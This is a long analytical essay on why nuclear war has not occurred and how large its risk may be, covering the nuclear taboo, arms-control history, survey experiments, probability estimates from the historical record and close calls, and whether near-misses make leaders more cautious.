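Tannenwald adds that several states without nuclear weapons attacked states that had them. China fought American forces in Korea, Argentina seized the Falklands, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel in 1991. She suggests that the attackers may have counted on the taboo to protect them.

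Schelling cites poison gas as another weapon that armies treated as different in kind, and notes that they did not use it in the Second World War. That is true of the fighting in Europe, but Japan used gas in China, and Italy had used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s. A 1925 treaty had banned the use of gas, but the ban failed where opponents could not retaliate with gas of their own. By contrast, states have refrained from using nuclear weapons for eighty-one years, even against opponents who were unlikely to retaliate.

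The evidence from individual wars is less clear. Schelling did not recall anyone in 1950 worrying that using nuclear weapons in Korea would set a precedent, so the taboo probably had little to do with the decision not to use them. In a newspaper version of the lecture, Schelling (2005) called the Egyptian armies that had crossed the Suez Canal "perfect targets" with no civilians nearby. But Dayan reportedly asked Meir to authorize preparations for a nuclear demonstration, so the idea was not unthinkable. Egypt also had a nuclear-armed patron in Moscow.

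The Soviet Union also backed North Vietnam. In 1967 four scientists from Jason, a group that advises the Pentagon, finished a study of nuclear options there and found few good targets. They warned that the Soviet Union might supply guerrillas with nuclear weapons to use on crowded American bases. In 1991 General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had his staff examine nuclear options against Iraq. They concluded that seriously damaging even one armoured division spread across the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons.

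Deterrence explains less in the Falklands and Afghanistan, because neither Argentina nor the Afghan guerrillas had an ally likely to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Schelling believed that nobody in Moscow would even have thought of using them in Afghanistan. A taboo would explain that, but so would the difficulty of hitting scattered guerrillas with a nuclear bomb. Military reasons can explain most of these decisions individually, but they explain less convincingly why no leader in any of these wars found a single use that seemed worthwhile.

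### Scientists, arms control and nuclear learning

Other writers argue that the superpowers learned what makes a nuclear war more likely. In *The emergence of cooperation*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler describes how a community of American scientists and strategists, including Schelling, worked out the theory of arms control in the late 1950s. They argued that two enemies who both feared a surprise attack could gain from arms limits without becoming friends. Several joined or advised the Kennedy administration. They also explained the theory to Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, which were private meetings between scientists from both blocs.

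Missile defence was the hardest test of shared beliefs. In June 1967 McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that defending cities against missiles would only make the other side build more missiles. Kosygin answered angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each side to two small defensive sites. Adler sees the treaty as the result of the Soviets adopting an American idea.

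Soviet leaders also had a simpler reason to sign. The US Senate had narrowly approved an American missile defence system in 1969, and they had cause to fear that American technology would pull ahead. They could have wanted the treaty without accepting the theory. Still, somebody had to think of limiting defences before anyone could negotiate limits, and Kosygin's reaction shows that the idea was far from obvious.

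Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, gives a less sweeping account. He found different degrees of learning in five areas: the weapons' destructive power, the problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of deterrent forces. Policy on the spread of weapons clearly changed. The Soviet Union helped China's bomb programme until 1959, then spent much of the 1960s negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the United States. The two sides' forces converged much less. Moscow kept most of its strategic warheads on large land-based missiles, which American strategists thought both vulnerable and threatening.

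### The statement of 1985

On 21 November 1985, after their first summit in Geneva, Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a sentence Reagan had used in 1982. Each side now had a public statement of what the other believed. Gorbachev went further than his predecessors. According to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control*, he held that security between the two powers could only be "mutual", whereas Khrushchev had often portrayed peaceful coexistence as a tool for defeating capitalism.

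Nye reads too much into the 1985 statement that nobody can win a nuclear war when he says it formally acknowledged the taboo. The statement is a claim about consequences, and a government can accept it while still planning to use nuclear weapons first in an emergency. NATO kept that option after 1985. The statement also came forty years after Hiroshima, too late to explain most of the peace. It may have helped with what followed, including the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles. But governments can make such statements without changing what they do. Russia repeated the sentence in January 2022 with the other four recognised nuclear states, then invaded Ukraine the next month and used nuclear threats to deter Western governments from responding.

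### The failure of the Baruch Plan

Knowing what the bomb could do was not enough to produce cooperation in 1946. That June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, and its inspectors could enter any country. No government could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

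Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before discussing controls. Neither side would go first. On 25 December Soviet scientists started their first nuclear reactor. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because it could not work without Soviet cooperation.

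The American and Soviet governments both understood what the atomic bomb could do. Soviet officials had visited Hiroshima soon after the bombing, and Soviet observers watched an American test in July 1946. The governments disagreed about who could be trusted during the transition to international control. Kritski and Almeida (2026) argue in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that efforts to build AI safeguards may lack urgency without a shared understanding of the risks, but in 1946 the two governments shared much of this understanding about nuclear weapons and still reached no agreement.

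Defenders of the shared-belief explanation can answer that the belief that war would ruin both sides did not yet exist. The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in the middle of 1946, enough to destroy several cities but not the Soviet Union. The belief in mutual ruin came with the hydrogen bomb. The Baruch Plan therefore shows that agreeing a weapon is terrible does not settle how to control it, but it is weak evidence about whether fear of mutual ruin later stopped leaders from going to war.

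### Whether a nuclear war could be won

A more serious difficulty is that American analysts argued for years about whether Soviet leaders shared the belief at all. In his 1977 essay *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War*, the Harvard historian Richard Pipes pointed to Soviet military writing that discussed victory, to large missiles suited to destroying American ones in their silos, and to an extensive civil defence programme. He added that a country that had lost some 20 million people in the Second World War might judge losses differently from one that had not.

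Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat and scholar of Soviet strategy, replied in 1978 using articles from the Soviet General Staff's confidential journal. He argued that officers wrote about winning because their job was to prepare for a possible war. He thought the political leaders accepted that each side could destroy the other, and that they wanted to avoid war.

Evidence from the Soviet side came after the Cold War. For a Pentagon-funded study published in 1995, John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers, officials and weapons designers. One of them, General Andrian Danilevich, described a 1972 exercise in which the General Staff told the leadership that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, destroy 85 per cent of industry and reduce the armed forces to a thousandth of their strength. Brezhnev then had to press a button to launch three missiles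 with dummy warheads. Danilevich said Brezhnev was pale and trembling, and asked his defence minister several times whether the exercise was safe.

Hines and colleagues concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far fear of nuclear war deterred Soviet leaders. That supports Garthoff's view of what the leadership believed, but the interviews also support part of Pipes's case. The officers had planned to fight a nuclear war if it came, had considered striking first if they saw an attack being prepared, and had not thought that their own vulnerability made anyone safer. The political scientist Jack Snyder (1988) says Soviet war-fighting doctrine began to change in the mid-1970s, so Pipes may have been describing ideas that were already losing influence.

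American doctrine was also inconsistent. In May 1982, six weeks after Reagan first said as president that a nuclear war cannot be won, the *New York Times* reported on a secret Pentagon planning document that required American forces to "prevail" in a long nuclear war. Andropov misread Reagan when he told his allies that Washington thought it could win, but his claim was consistent with the document.

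### What surveys find about the taboo

The political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the taboo directly in *Atomic Aversion* (2013), an experiment on the American public. Participants read a mock news story about a terrorist group building a nuclear bomb in Syria. The president could attack the site with nuclear or conventional missiles, and both would kill about the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on which version of the story participants read.

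About a fifth of participants preferred the nuclear strike when the two options were equally effective, and just over half did when the conventional strike was half as likely to work as the nuclear one. The researchers concluded that Americans have only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, and that their views depend mainly on how useful the weapons are militarily.

Sagan and Valentino's later experiment, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), posed a much harsher choice. In its scenario, Iran has attacked an American warship and a ground invasion has stalled. The president can continue the invasion, with 20,000 American soldiers expected to die, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. About 56 per cent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent still did when it would kill two million. When conventional bombing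 would cause the 100,000 deaths instead, about 67 per cent preferred the attack. Making the attack nuclear reduced support by about 11 or 12 percentage points. Narang and Sagan report that surveys in Israel, India and France also suggest that no taboo restrains the public in those countries.

These results undermine the claim that ordinary people find nuclear use unthinkable, which matters because Tannenwald associates the taboo with widespread popular revulsion. They are weaker evidence about leaders, who would have to give the order and face furious allies. None of the opponents in these scenarios could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the experiments don't test the belief that a war between nuclear powers would be ruinous. An essay in War on the Rocks sensibly concludes that the taboo almost certainly exists but is unlikely to prevent nuclear use on its own.

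### What the rivals agreed on

By the mid-1950s, some top leaders in both governments believed that an all-out nuclear war would be a disaster for their own country, whoever won. There is strong evidence that both leaderships held this belief by the 1970s. From the 1960s, both also acted as though the line between conventional and nuclear war was worth preserving, and as though more nuclear-armed states would be bad for them.

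NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, never agreed about who was likely to start a war. The historian Vojtech Mastny, quoted in an essay published by the Cato Institute, studied the Pact's documents and found that all its scenarios "presumed a war started by NATO". NATO planned for a Soviet attack. The two sides also disagreed about whether a nuclear war could stay small. American strategists designed limited strikes to persuade Moscow to stop, while Soviet spokesmen insisted that any nuclear use would lead to all-out war. In 1982 the Soviet Union promised never to use nuclear weapons first. NATO did not believe the promise or make one of its own, and Russia dropped it in 1993.

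They also continued to disagree about missile defence, despite the 1972 treaty. In October 1986, eleven months after declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won, Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and came close to agreeing to abolish their nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed over Reagan's plan for defences in space, which he saw as protection against missiles and Gorbachev saw as a possible shield for an American first strike.

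## How much risk the record implies

The opposing governments in the Cold War disagreed about how likely nuclear war was, and scholars such as Rendall and Tertrais still do. The world has gone eighty-one years without a nuclear war, and simple arithmetic shows how much we can infer from that.

### What eighty-one quiet years rule out

Suppose the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for one year is 1 − p, so the chance of avoiding it for 81 years in a row is (1 − p)^81.

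| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3.6% | 5% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

A nuclear war risk of 5 per cent a year is hard to believe, because the chance of avoiding war for this long would then have been only about one in sixty. Statisticians often set the upper limit at the risk that would leave a 5 per cent chance of a record without nuclear war, which here is about 3.6 per cent a year. Counting from the first Soviet test in 1949 raises the limit only to 3.8 per cent.

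Below that line the record is much less informative. Eighty-one years without nuclear war are only about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent. Someone who began undecided between those two figures should now lean only slightly towards the lower one. It would take about 300 such years to bring the line down to 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to bring it to 0.1 per cent.

The risk also varied from year to year. If it had been 30 per cent in 1962 and 0.1 per cent in every other year, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would have been 65 per cent, the same as with a constant annual risk of about 0.5 per cent. That average would be five times the risk in an ordinary year and far below the risk in a year with another Cuban missile crisis.

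### Whether survivors can trust the record

If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to estimate the risk. Survivors therefore always see a history without extinction, however dangerous that history was. This is called an observer selection effect.

In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used the term "anthropic shadow" for catastrophes that people could never find in their own past, because they would have left no one to look. They argued that this gap in the record leads people to underestimate the risk of events that could wipe out humanity, such as large asteroid impacts. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) applies the idea to nuclear weapons and concludes that the continuing risk is higher than the historical frequency suggests.

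The shadow argument could make a large difference. By the ordinary calculation, a record without nuclear war is nearly 60 times as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as at 5 per cent. But if any nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone able to look back would see such a record at either level of risk. On the shadow argument, the record would then give no reason to prefer the lower figure.

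The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees, and argues in a working paper, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, that the shadow does not bias estimates based on the historical record. People who make the shadow argument assume that somebody is here to look back, and then consider what that person would see. But anybody is much more likely to be here if the risk was low, so our existence is also evidence that it was low. The philosopher John Leslie used the example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could never have observed a hit, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. If this reasoning is right, the figures in the table need no correction.

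For nuclear war, less depends on who wins this argument, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Suppose the risk had been 5 per cent a year, and that a war would have left half as many people to look back on it. Even on the shadow argument, the chance that someone looking back would see a quiet record is

0.016 / (0.016 + 0.984 × 0.5) ≈ 3%

which is not much more than the original 1.6 per cent. If a war would have left only 1 per cent as many people, the figure would be 61 per cent. The shadow therefore matters for wars that nearly everyone would die in. It cannot explain why no submarine has ever fired a nuclear torpedo in anger, since plenty of people would have been around to remember it.

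### What the close calls add

Suppose there have been n close calls, and that each had a chance q of becoming a nuclear war. The chance that all of them ended safely is (1 − q)^n, which is about e^(−nq) when q is small. Baum and colleagues compiled a list of 60 incidents, which gives these results:

| Chance that an incident becomes a nuclear war (q) | Chance of escaping all 60 | Implied average risk over 81 years |
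|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 0.07% a year |
| 1% | 55% | 0.7% a year |
| 5% | 5% | 3.7% a year |

The yearly risk depends heavily on q, the chance that a close call ends in nuclear war. The record is little help in estimating q because every close call ended safely, and a longer list would not help much. Sixty safe endings suggest that q is below about 5 per cent, and 120 would suggest that it is below about 2.5 per cent. But 120 close calls over the same period would also be twice as frequent, so the upper limit on the yearly risk is about 3.7 per cent in both cases. That is almost exactly the limit obtained by counting only the years without nuclear war.

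A long list of close calls that ended safely is also what we would expect if such incidents nearly always end safely. The number of close calls, which people often cite as proof that the world was in great danger, is therefore not enough to show it. To infer a high risk from the list, we need some other reason to think that q is large, such as evidence that an officer really was about to fire. This is why Pelopidas and Tertrais can draw opposite conclusions from the same events.

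Even people in the same room estimated q very differently. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen reported that the president put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that the risk of the crisis going nuclear may have been as large as one in a hundred.

The incidents also differ too much to share one value of q. Baum and colleagues include the Cuban missile crisis, the Islamic State's attempt in 2014 to buy "red mercury" (a nuclear material that does not exist) and the Second World War, the only entry that ended in nuclear attack. Suppose that five of the 60 incidents each had a 10 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war and the other 55 each had a 0.1 per cent chance. The chance of getting through all 60 without nuclear war would be 56 per cent, and the five serious incidents would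 account for about nine-tenths of the danger. Finding out what happened aboard B-59 would therefore improve the estimate more than adding a dozen minor alarms to the list.

The formula also assumes that the incidents were independent. But several of the worst happened within days of each other in October 1962, when one nuclear explosion would have made every other alarm harder to dismiss.

### Close calls that stay secret

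The number of close calls is also uncertain. Lewis and colleagues count thirteen, and Tertrais reviewed 37 alleged crises and incidents. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* counts twelve occasions when leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons and thirteen that might have led to accidental or unauthorised use. These writers define close calls differently, but all rely on what governments have made public.

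Governments have strong incentives to hide such events, and they may not know about all of them. Bennett points out that top leaders may never hear of a near-accident, and that the people who nearly caused it may not realise it. NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. Baum and colleagues expect that their list covers a larger share of American incidents than of others, because the United States is relatively open. The list still has gaps, since they found no case that might have led to an accidental nuclear explosion on foreign soil, even though American nuclear bombs fell on Spain in 1966.

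Suppose another 60 incidents are still secret, and that each had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a nuclear war, like the known ones. The chance of getting through all 120 without a nuclear war would be 30 per cent instead of 55 per cent, and the implied yearly risk would double to about 1.5 per cent. If the secret incidents were mostly trivial, they would barely change these estimates.

Airlines and anaesthetists have made their work much safer by studying close calls. Bennett notes that they have enough incidents and accidents to learn from. So they can find out how often a given mistake leads to a death. Nobody can work out how often a false alarm would lead to nuclear war, so Bennett expects case studies to show which routes to war deserve attention, but not to produce a precise figure for the risk.

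### Models that break a war into steps

Engineers have a method for estimating the risk of disasters that have never happened. They split the disaster into a chain of smaller failures, estimate the chance of each and multiply. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, describes applying this method to a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis. Hellman, a Stanford engineer who helped to invent public-key cryptography, used four steps:

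| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| An event occurs that could start a crisis | 6% a year |
| The event leads to a major crisis | 1 in 3 |
| The crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% |
| That use leads to full-scale war | 10% to 50% |

Multiplying the low estimates gives 0.02 per cent a year, and the high ones 0.5 per cent. Hellman calls this range a lower bound because it covers only one route to war. He thinks the failure rate from all causes is on the order of 1 per cent a year.

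The first two estimates come from history. Hellman counted three possible starting events in fifty years, one of which became a crisis. Baum and colleagues object that with slightly different luck there might have been one such event, or five. But the number of starting events cancels out, because three events in fifty years times a one-in-three chance of becoming a crisis is one crisis in fifty years. The rest of the answer depends on the last two steps, for which there are no data, so Hellman had to choose their ranges by judgement.

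His later estimates depend even more on judgement. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares the risk before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, that is an increase from about 1.2 per cent a year to 17 per cent. Even at the higher rate, there would be a 58 per cent chance of getting through three years safely, so a few years without disaster are only weak evidence against his estimate.

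Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, studied a different route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. They followed an alarm up the American chain of command and assumed that Russia's was similar. Between 1977 and 1983, NORAD held between 43 and 255 first-stage conferences a year to check a possible missile launch. It held two second-stage conferences, which assess a threat, in each of three of those years and none in the other four. At the third stage, officers brief the president, who decides whether to launch. No American alarm is known to have reached that stage, and Barrett and colleagues count the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as the one Russian equivalent.

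They then ran 10,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median risk was 0.9 per cent a year and the mean was 2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. The top of that range is hard to reconcile with history. They assume the present warning systems were in place by 1975, and at 7 per cent a year there would be only about a one-in-forty chance of avoiding nuclear war from then to 2026. When they assumed that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 per cent a year.

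The last step is again the weak point. No leader has ever launched on a false alarm, so Barrett and colleagues used a statistical rule that treats every possible failure rate as equally likely before any evidence is considered. After one safe ending, the rule gives an average chance of one in three that the next case will end badly, and after ten, one in twelve. With so few cases, the starting assumption influences the answer more than the evidence does. The rule also partly offsets the benefit of having fewer false alarms, because fewer alarms provide less evidence that officers reject them, which raises the estimated chance that officers will pass one on.

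Baum and colleagues tried to identify every important route to nuclear war and found fourteen. Three involve deliberate escalation, which deterrence should be best at preventing, and the other eleven involve some kind of mistake. The researchers chose not to estimate any probabilities, because that would require "considerable guesswork".

*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies study that Congress requested in its defence legislation for 2020, reviewed methods for assessing the risk but did not estimate it. The committee found little direct evidence on which to base a probability, and noted that analysts often have only expert judgement to rely on. Katzenstein goes further and calls the odds incalculable, although he also thinks the writer Nate Silver's figure of 0.35 per cent a year is not unreasonable.

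The National Academies committee concluded that comparing the risks of different options may be more useful to decision makers than estimating absolute risks. For example, Barrett and colleagues estimated that the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because leaders would have more time to check a warning. Even if both figures were ten times too high, moving the submarines would still be worthwhile, provided that the model is right about how much the extra time helps.

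### What experts and forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask people to estimate the risk. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among the experts and 1 per cent among the superforecasters. A sample of the American public said 10 per cent.

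The study also collects earlier surveys, whose questions differ a good deal:

| Who answered | What they were asked about | Median | Roughly per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years, including by terrorists | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons reducing the human population by at least 10% by 2100 | 8% | 0.1% |
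| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

The figures vary partly because the questions differed, and a single nuclear explosion is more likely than a war that kills a tenth of humanity. But in 2024 the experts and superforecasters answered the same question and still differed by a factor of five. The record cannot show which group is right, because all these figures are below the 3.6 per cent line.

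These forecasts are not independent evidence about what kept the peace, either, because the participants' existing explanations of the past shaped their estimates. Williams and colleagues report that the less worried participants cited the long success of deterrence and improvements in safety mechanisms, while the more worried ones cited current wars, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control. Superforecasters have also shown their skill mainly on questions resolved within months, and that skill may not carry over to forecasting a rare catastrophe over the next two decades.

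The comparisons may again be the more useful answers. The median participant thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25 per cent, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk. Experts also thought a secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by a quarter, but gave it only a 15 per cent chance of being set up.

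Some gloomier headlines come from surveys that count people instead of averaging probabilities. Malay Mail (2025) reports that in the Atlantic Council's survey of strategists for 2025, 51.6 per cent expected that nobody would use a nuclear weapon within ten years, and 24.2 per cent expected North Korea to use one. In the next edition, *Welcome to 2036* (Atlantic Council, 2026), 40 per cent expected another world war within a decade. These percentages can't be read as probabilities, because if everyone in a group put the chance of a war at 30 per cent, they might all answer no when asked whether they expected one.

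Whether any of these risks is tolerable is a separate and easier question. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, cite the American benchmark for nuclear power, which is less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of running a reactor. They suggest that states might aim to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in 10 million a year. The low end of Barrett and colleagues' range for war by false alarm, 0.02 per cent a year, is 2,000 times that. A record without accidental launches could never show that a government had met such a target, because it would have to last about 30 million years.

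## Whether close calls lead to restraint

Most estimates of nuclear risk assume that surviving one close call doesn't change the odds of surviving the next. Many people who work on arms control think a narrow escape improves those odds, because it frightens leaders into building safeguards. Some people who worry about AI hope for a similar effect from a "warning shot", a harmful or alarming event that falls short of catastrophe but changes minds about a larger risk.

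### What followed the Cuban missile crisis

The events of 1963 are the best evidence for the belief that close calls lead to restraint. On 10 June Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Ten days later the superpowers agreed to set up the hotline, and on 5 August they and Britain signed the test ban. This would have surprised most observers a year earlier, because the superpowers had recently clashed over Berlin, a downed U-2 and the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba (Not Even Past, *Crises as catalysts*). In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, Allison (2022) draws six lessons for arms control from the crisis, including that nuclear powers must restrain themselves and find ways to persuade their rivals to do the same.

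But the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, four years before the Cuban missile crisis. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain proposed a treaty very similar to the final one, and the Soviet Union turned it down. The crisis may explain why Khrushchev changed his mind.

The change may also have had other causes. The historian James Cameron (2020) argues that American leaders in the 1960s and 1970s used arms control to manage several threats to the global balance of power, beginning with the dispute over Germany's future. In his account, the Cuban crisis was the last of a series of standoffs, most of them over Berlin, that pushed American policymakers towards arms control. A test ban would also make it harder for West Germany to build a bomb, which Moscow badly wanted to prevent.

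The crisis had a different effect on Soviet weapons policy. Soon after it ended, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The Soviet Union had a few dozen intercontinental missiles in October 1962 and more than a thousand by 1970. Some of that build-up, like the test ban, was planned before the crisis. Still, Soviet officials could be as frightened by the crisis as Kennedy was and conclude that they needed more missiles.

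### What followed the alarms of 1979 to 1983

After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, NORAD repaired its equipment and changed its rules on evidence. But on 25 July 1980, less than eight weeks after the second alarm, Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which called for more flexible ways of fighting a nuclear war. Brzezinski, who had taken the phone calls on the night of that alarm, was one of the directive's main supporters. Nothing suggests that the alarm caused the directive, but the alarm did not stop him from supporting it.

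Petrov's alarm in September 1983 stayed secret until after the Cold War, so it could not have frightened the public or American leaders. Able Archer was more likely to have changed American policy, because reports of Soviet alarm eventually reached Reagan. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the two countries' common interest in avoiding war. He wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were afraid of the United States.

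However, Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and he had announced his plan for missile defence eight months before the exercise. In October 1983 he watched a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. The effect of the exercise is hard to separate from those of the film and his existing views.

Able Archer did not lead immediately to arms control. On 23 November 1983, twelve days after the exercise ended, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles because new American ones were arriving in West Germany. The two governments did not return to nuclear arms talks until March 1985, the month Gorbachev took power, and they signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987. By then so much had changed in Moscow that the 1983 scare was at most a contributing cause of the treaty.

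These cases suggest that governments fix specific faults more readily than they limit weapons. The hotline and NORAD's new rules each dealt with a particular weakness and required giving up little military advantage. Limits on arsenals were much rarer, came later and depended on who was in power.

### What leaders already believed

Sarah Bidgood, a researcher at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, tested the idea that only another Cuban missile crisis would bring the United States and Russia back to negotiations. In *Do Nuclear Crises Lead to Arms Control* (2024), she used archives to compare what leaders thought before taking office with what they did after a nuclear crisis, and concluded that the evidence does not support the idea.

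In a later interview, *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today's Nuclear World*, Bidgood (2025) explained that some crises led to arms control and others did not. When arms control followed, the leader had usually already valued it as a way to prevent nuclear war. Kennedy had strongly supported it long before October 1962, and the crisis gave him a better opportunity to act. A president who thought a more credible deterrent was the best protection could respond to the same crisis by building more weapons. IPS reports that, at the May 2026 event on close calls, she added that such a leader might seek new ways to threaten nuclear use at several levels of conflict.

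On this view, a close call can convince two leaders that nuclear war is more likely than they had thought, yet lead them to respond differently because they disagree about how to prevent it. For example, one might propose a treaty while the other orders missiles. If each then sees the other's response as proof of bad faith, the close call could leave them worse off.

Bidgood's argument depends on the evidence about what leaders believed before each crisis. Kennedy's beliefs are harder to establish than they first appear. He campaigned in 1960 on a supposed "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, then enlarged the American missile force. A historian writing in early 1962 could have found evidence that he believed in arms control and evidence that he believed in a bigger deterrent. Someone who already knew about the test ban might give too much weight to the evidence for arms control. Bidgood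 answers that the archives show what leaders believed before they were elected, and that these beliefs changed little in office.

Beliefs alone also can't explain the timing. Kennedy wanted a test ban in 1961 and 1962 but got one only in 1963. Bidgood accepts that the crisis helped. In another talk, *Why Leaders Pursue Arms Control*, she presented a theory of how crises and existing beliefs work together. The crisis may therefore have been necessary for a treaty in 1963, even though it taught Kennedy nothing new about the value of one.

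A treaty also needs a willing leader on the other side. Bidgood warns that American researchers may never see the records that would show what Putin or China's leader, Xi Jinping, believes about nuclear risk. She advises electing leaders who already value arms control, because leaders have a good deal of freedom once in office. Kennedy, for example, halted atmospheric tests on his own authority before the Soviet Union had agreed to anything.

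### Fear as a teacher

The political scientist Michael Cohen gives fear a larger role. In *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017), he argues that leaders of new nuclear powers often behave recklessly at first, then become cautious after a crisis in which they personally feared that nuclear war was about to start. Psychologists have found that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example. Leaders who have spent several nights expecting a nuclear war can easily picture one, so they may judge it more likely.

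Cohen's main examples are Khrushchev and Pervez Musharraf of Pakistan. Khrushchev issued ultimatums over Berlin in 1958 and 1961 and sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, but did not start a comparable confrontation afterwards. Musharraf, as army chief, sent soldiers into Indian-held territory at Kargil in 1999. In 2001 and 2002, when he was president, the Indian and Pakistani armies faced each other for months after terrorists attacked the Indian parliament. He later agreed to a ceasefire in Kashmir and to secret peace talks.

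Both leaders had other reasons to become more careful. Khrushchev had failed in Berlin and Cuba, and Musharraf was under heavy American pressure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Cohen's and Bidgood's accounts are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Cohen mainly explains why a leader stops provoking crises, while Bidgood explains why a leader pursues arms control. A frightened leader can stop provoking rivals and still build weapons, which is roughly what the Soviet Union did after 1962.

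In "The Limits of Nuclear Learning in the New Nuclear Age", a chapter in Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller doubt that such caution will spread or last. Cohen's mechanism gives one reason for doubt, because if caution comes from having been afraid, it is lost when the leader who was afraid leaves office. Khrushchev fell from power in 1964 and Musharraf in 2008. The prime ministers who led India and Pakistan during the fighting of 2019 and 2025 had not been in charge in 2002.

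Their successors may draw a different lesson from the history. India and Pakistan have been through several crises without a nuclear war, and someone who did not live through the fear may reasonably take this as evidence that the two countries can control an escalation. Clary warned against that conclusion after May 2025.

### Experiments on close calls

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied this reaction in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. They asked students and people who worked for NASA to rate the manager of a space mission. Participants read that the manager's decisions had led to a success, a failure or a close call, in which only chance had prevented a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a close call as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were clearly different.

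In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who had information about earlier close calls were more likely to take the risk than those who did not. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the statistical risk, which people can calculate, from the risk they feel. Close calls seemed to make participants feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

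The effect extends beyond spacecraft to natural disasters, and experts show it too. In a later experiment, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin asked members of the public and experts in risk and natural disasters about flood insurance. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that those whose scenario included an earlier escape from flooding chose less insurance, and some chose none. People who had escaped a hurricane by chance were also less willing to evacuate before the next one.

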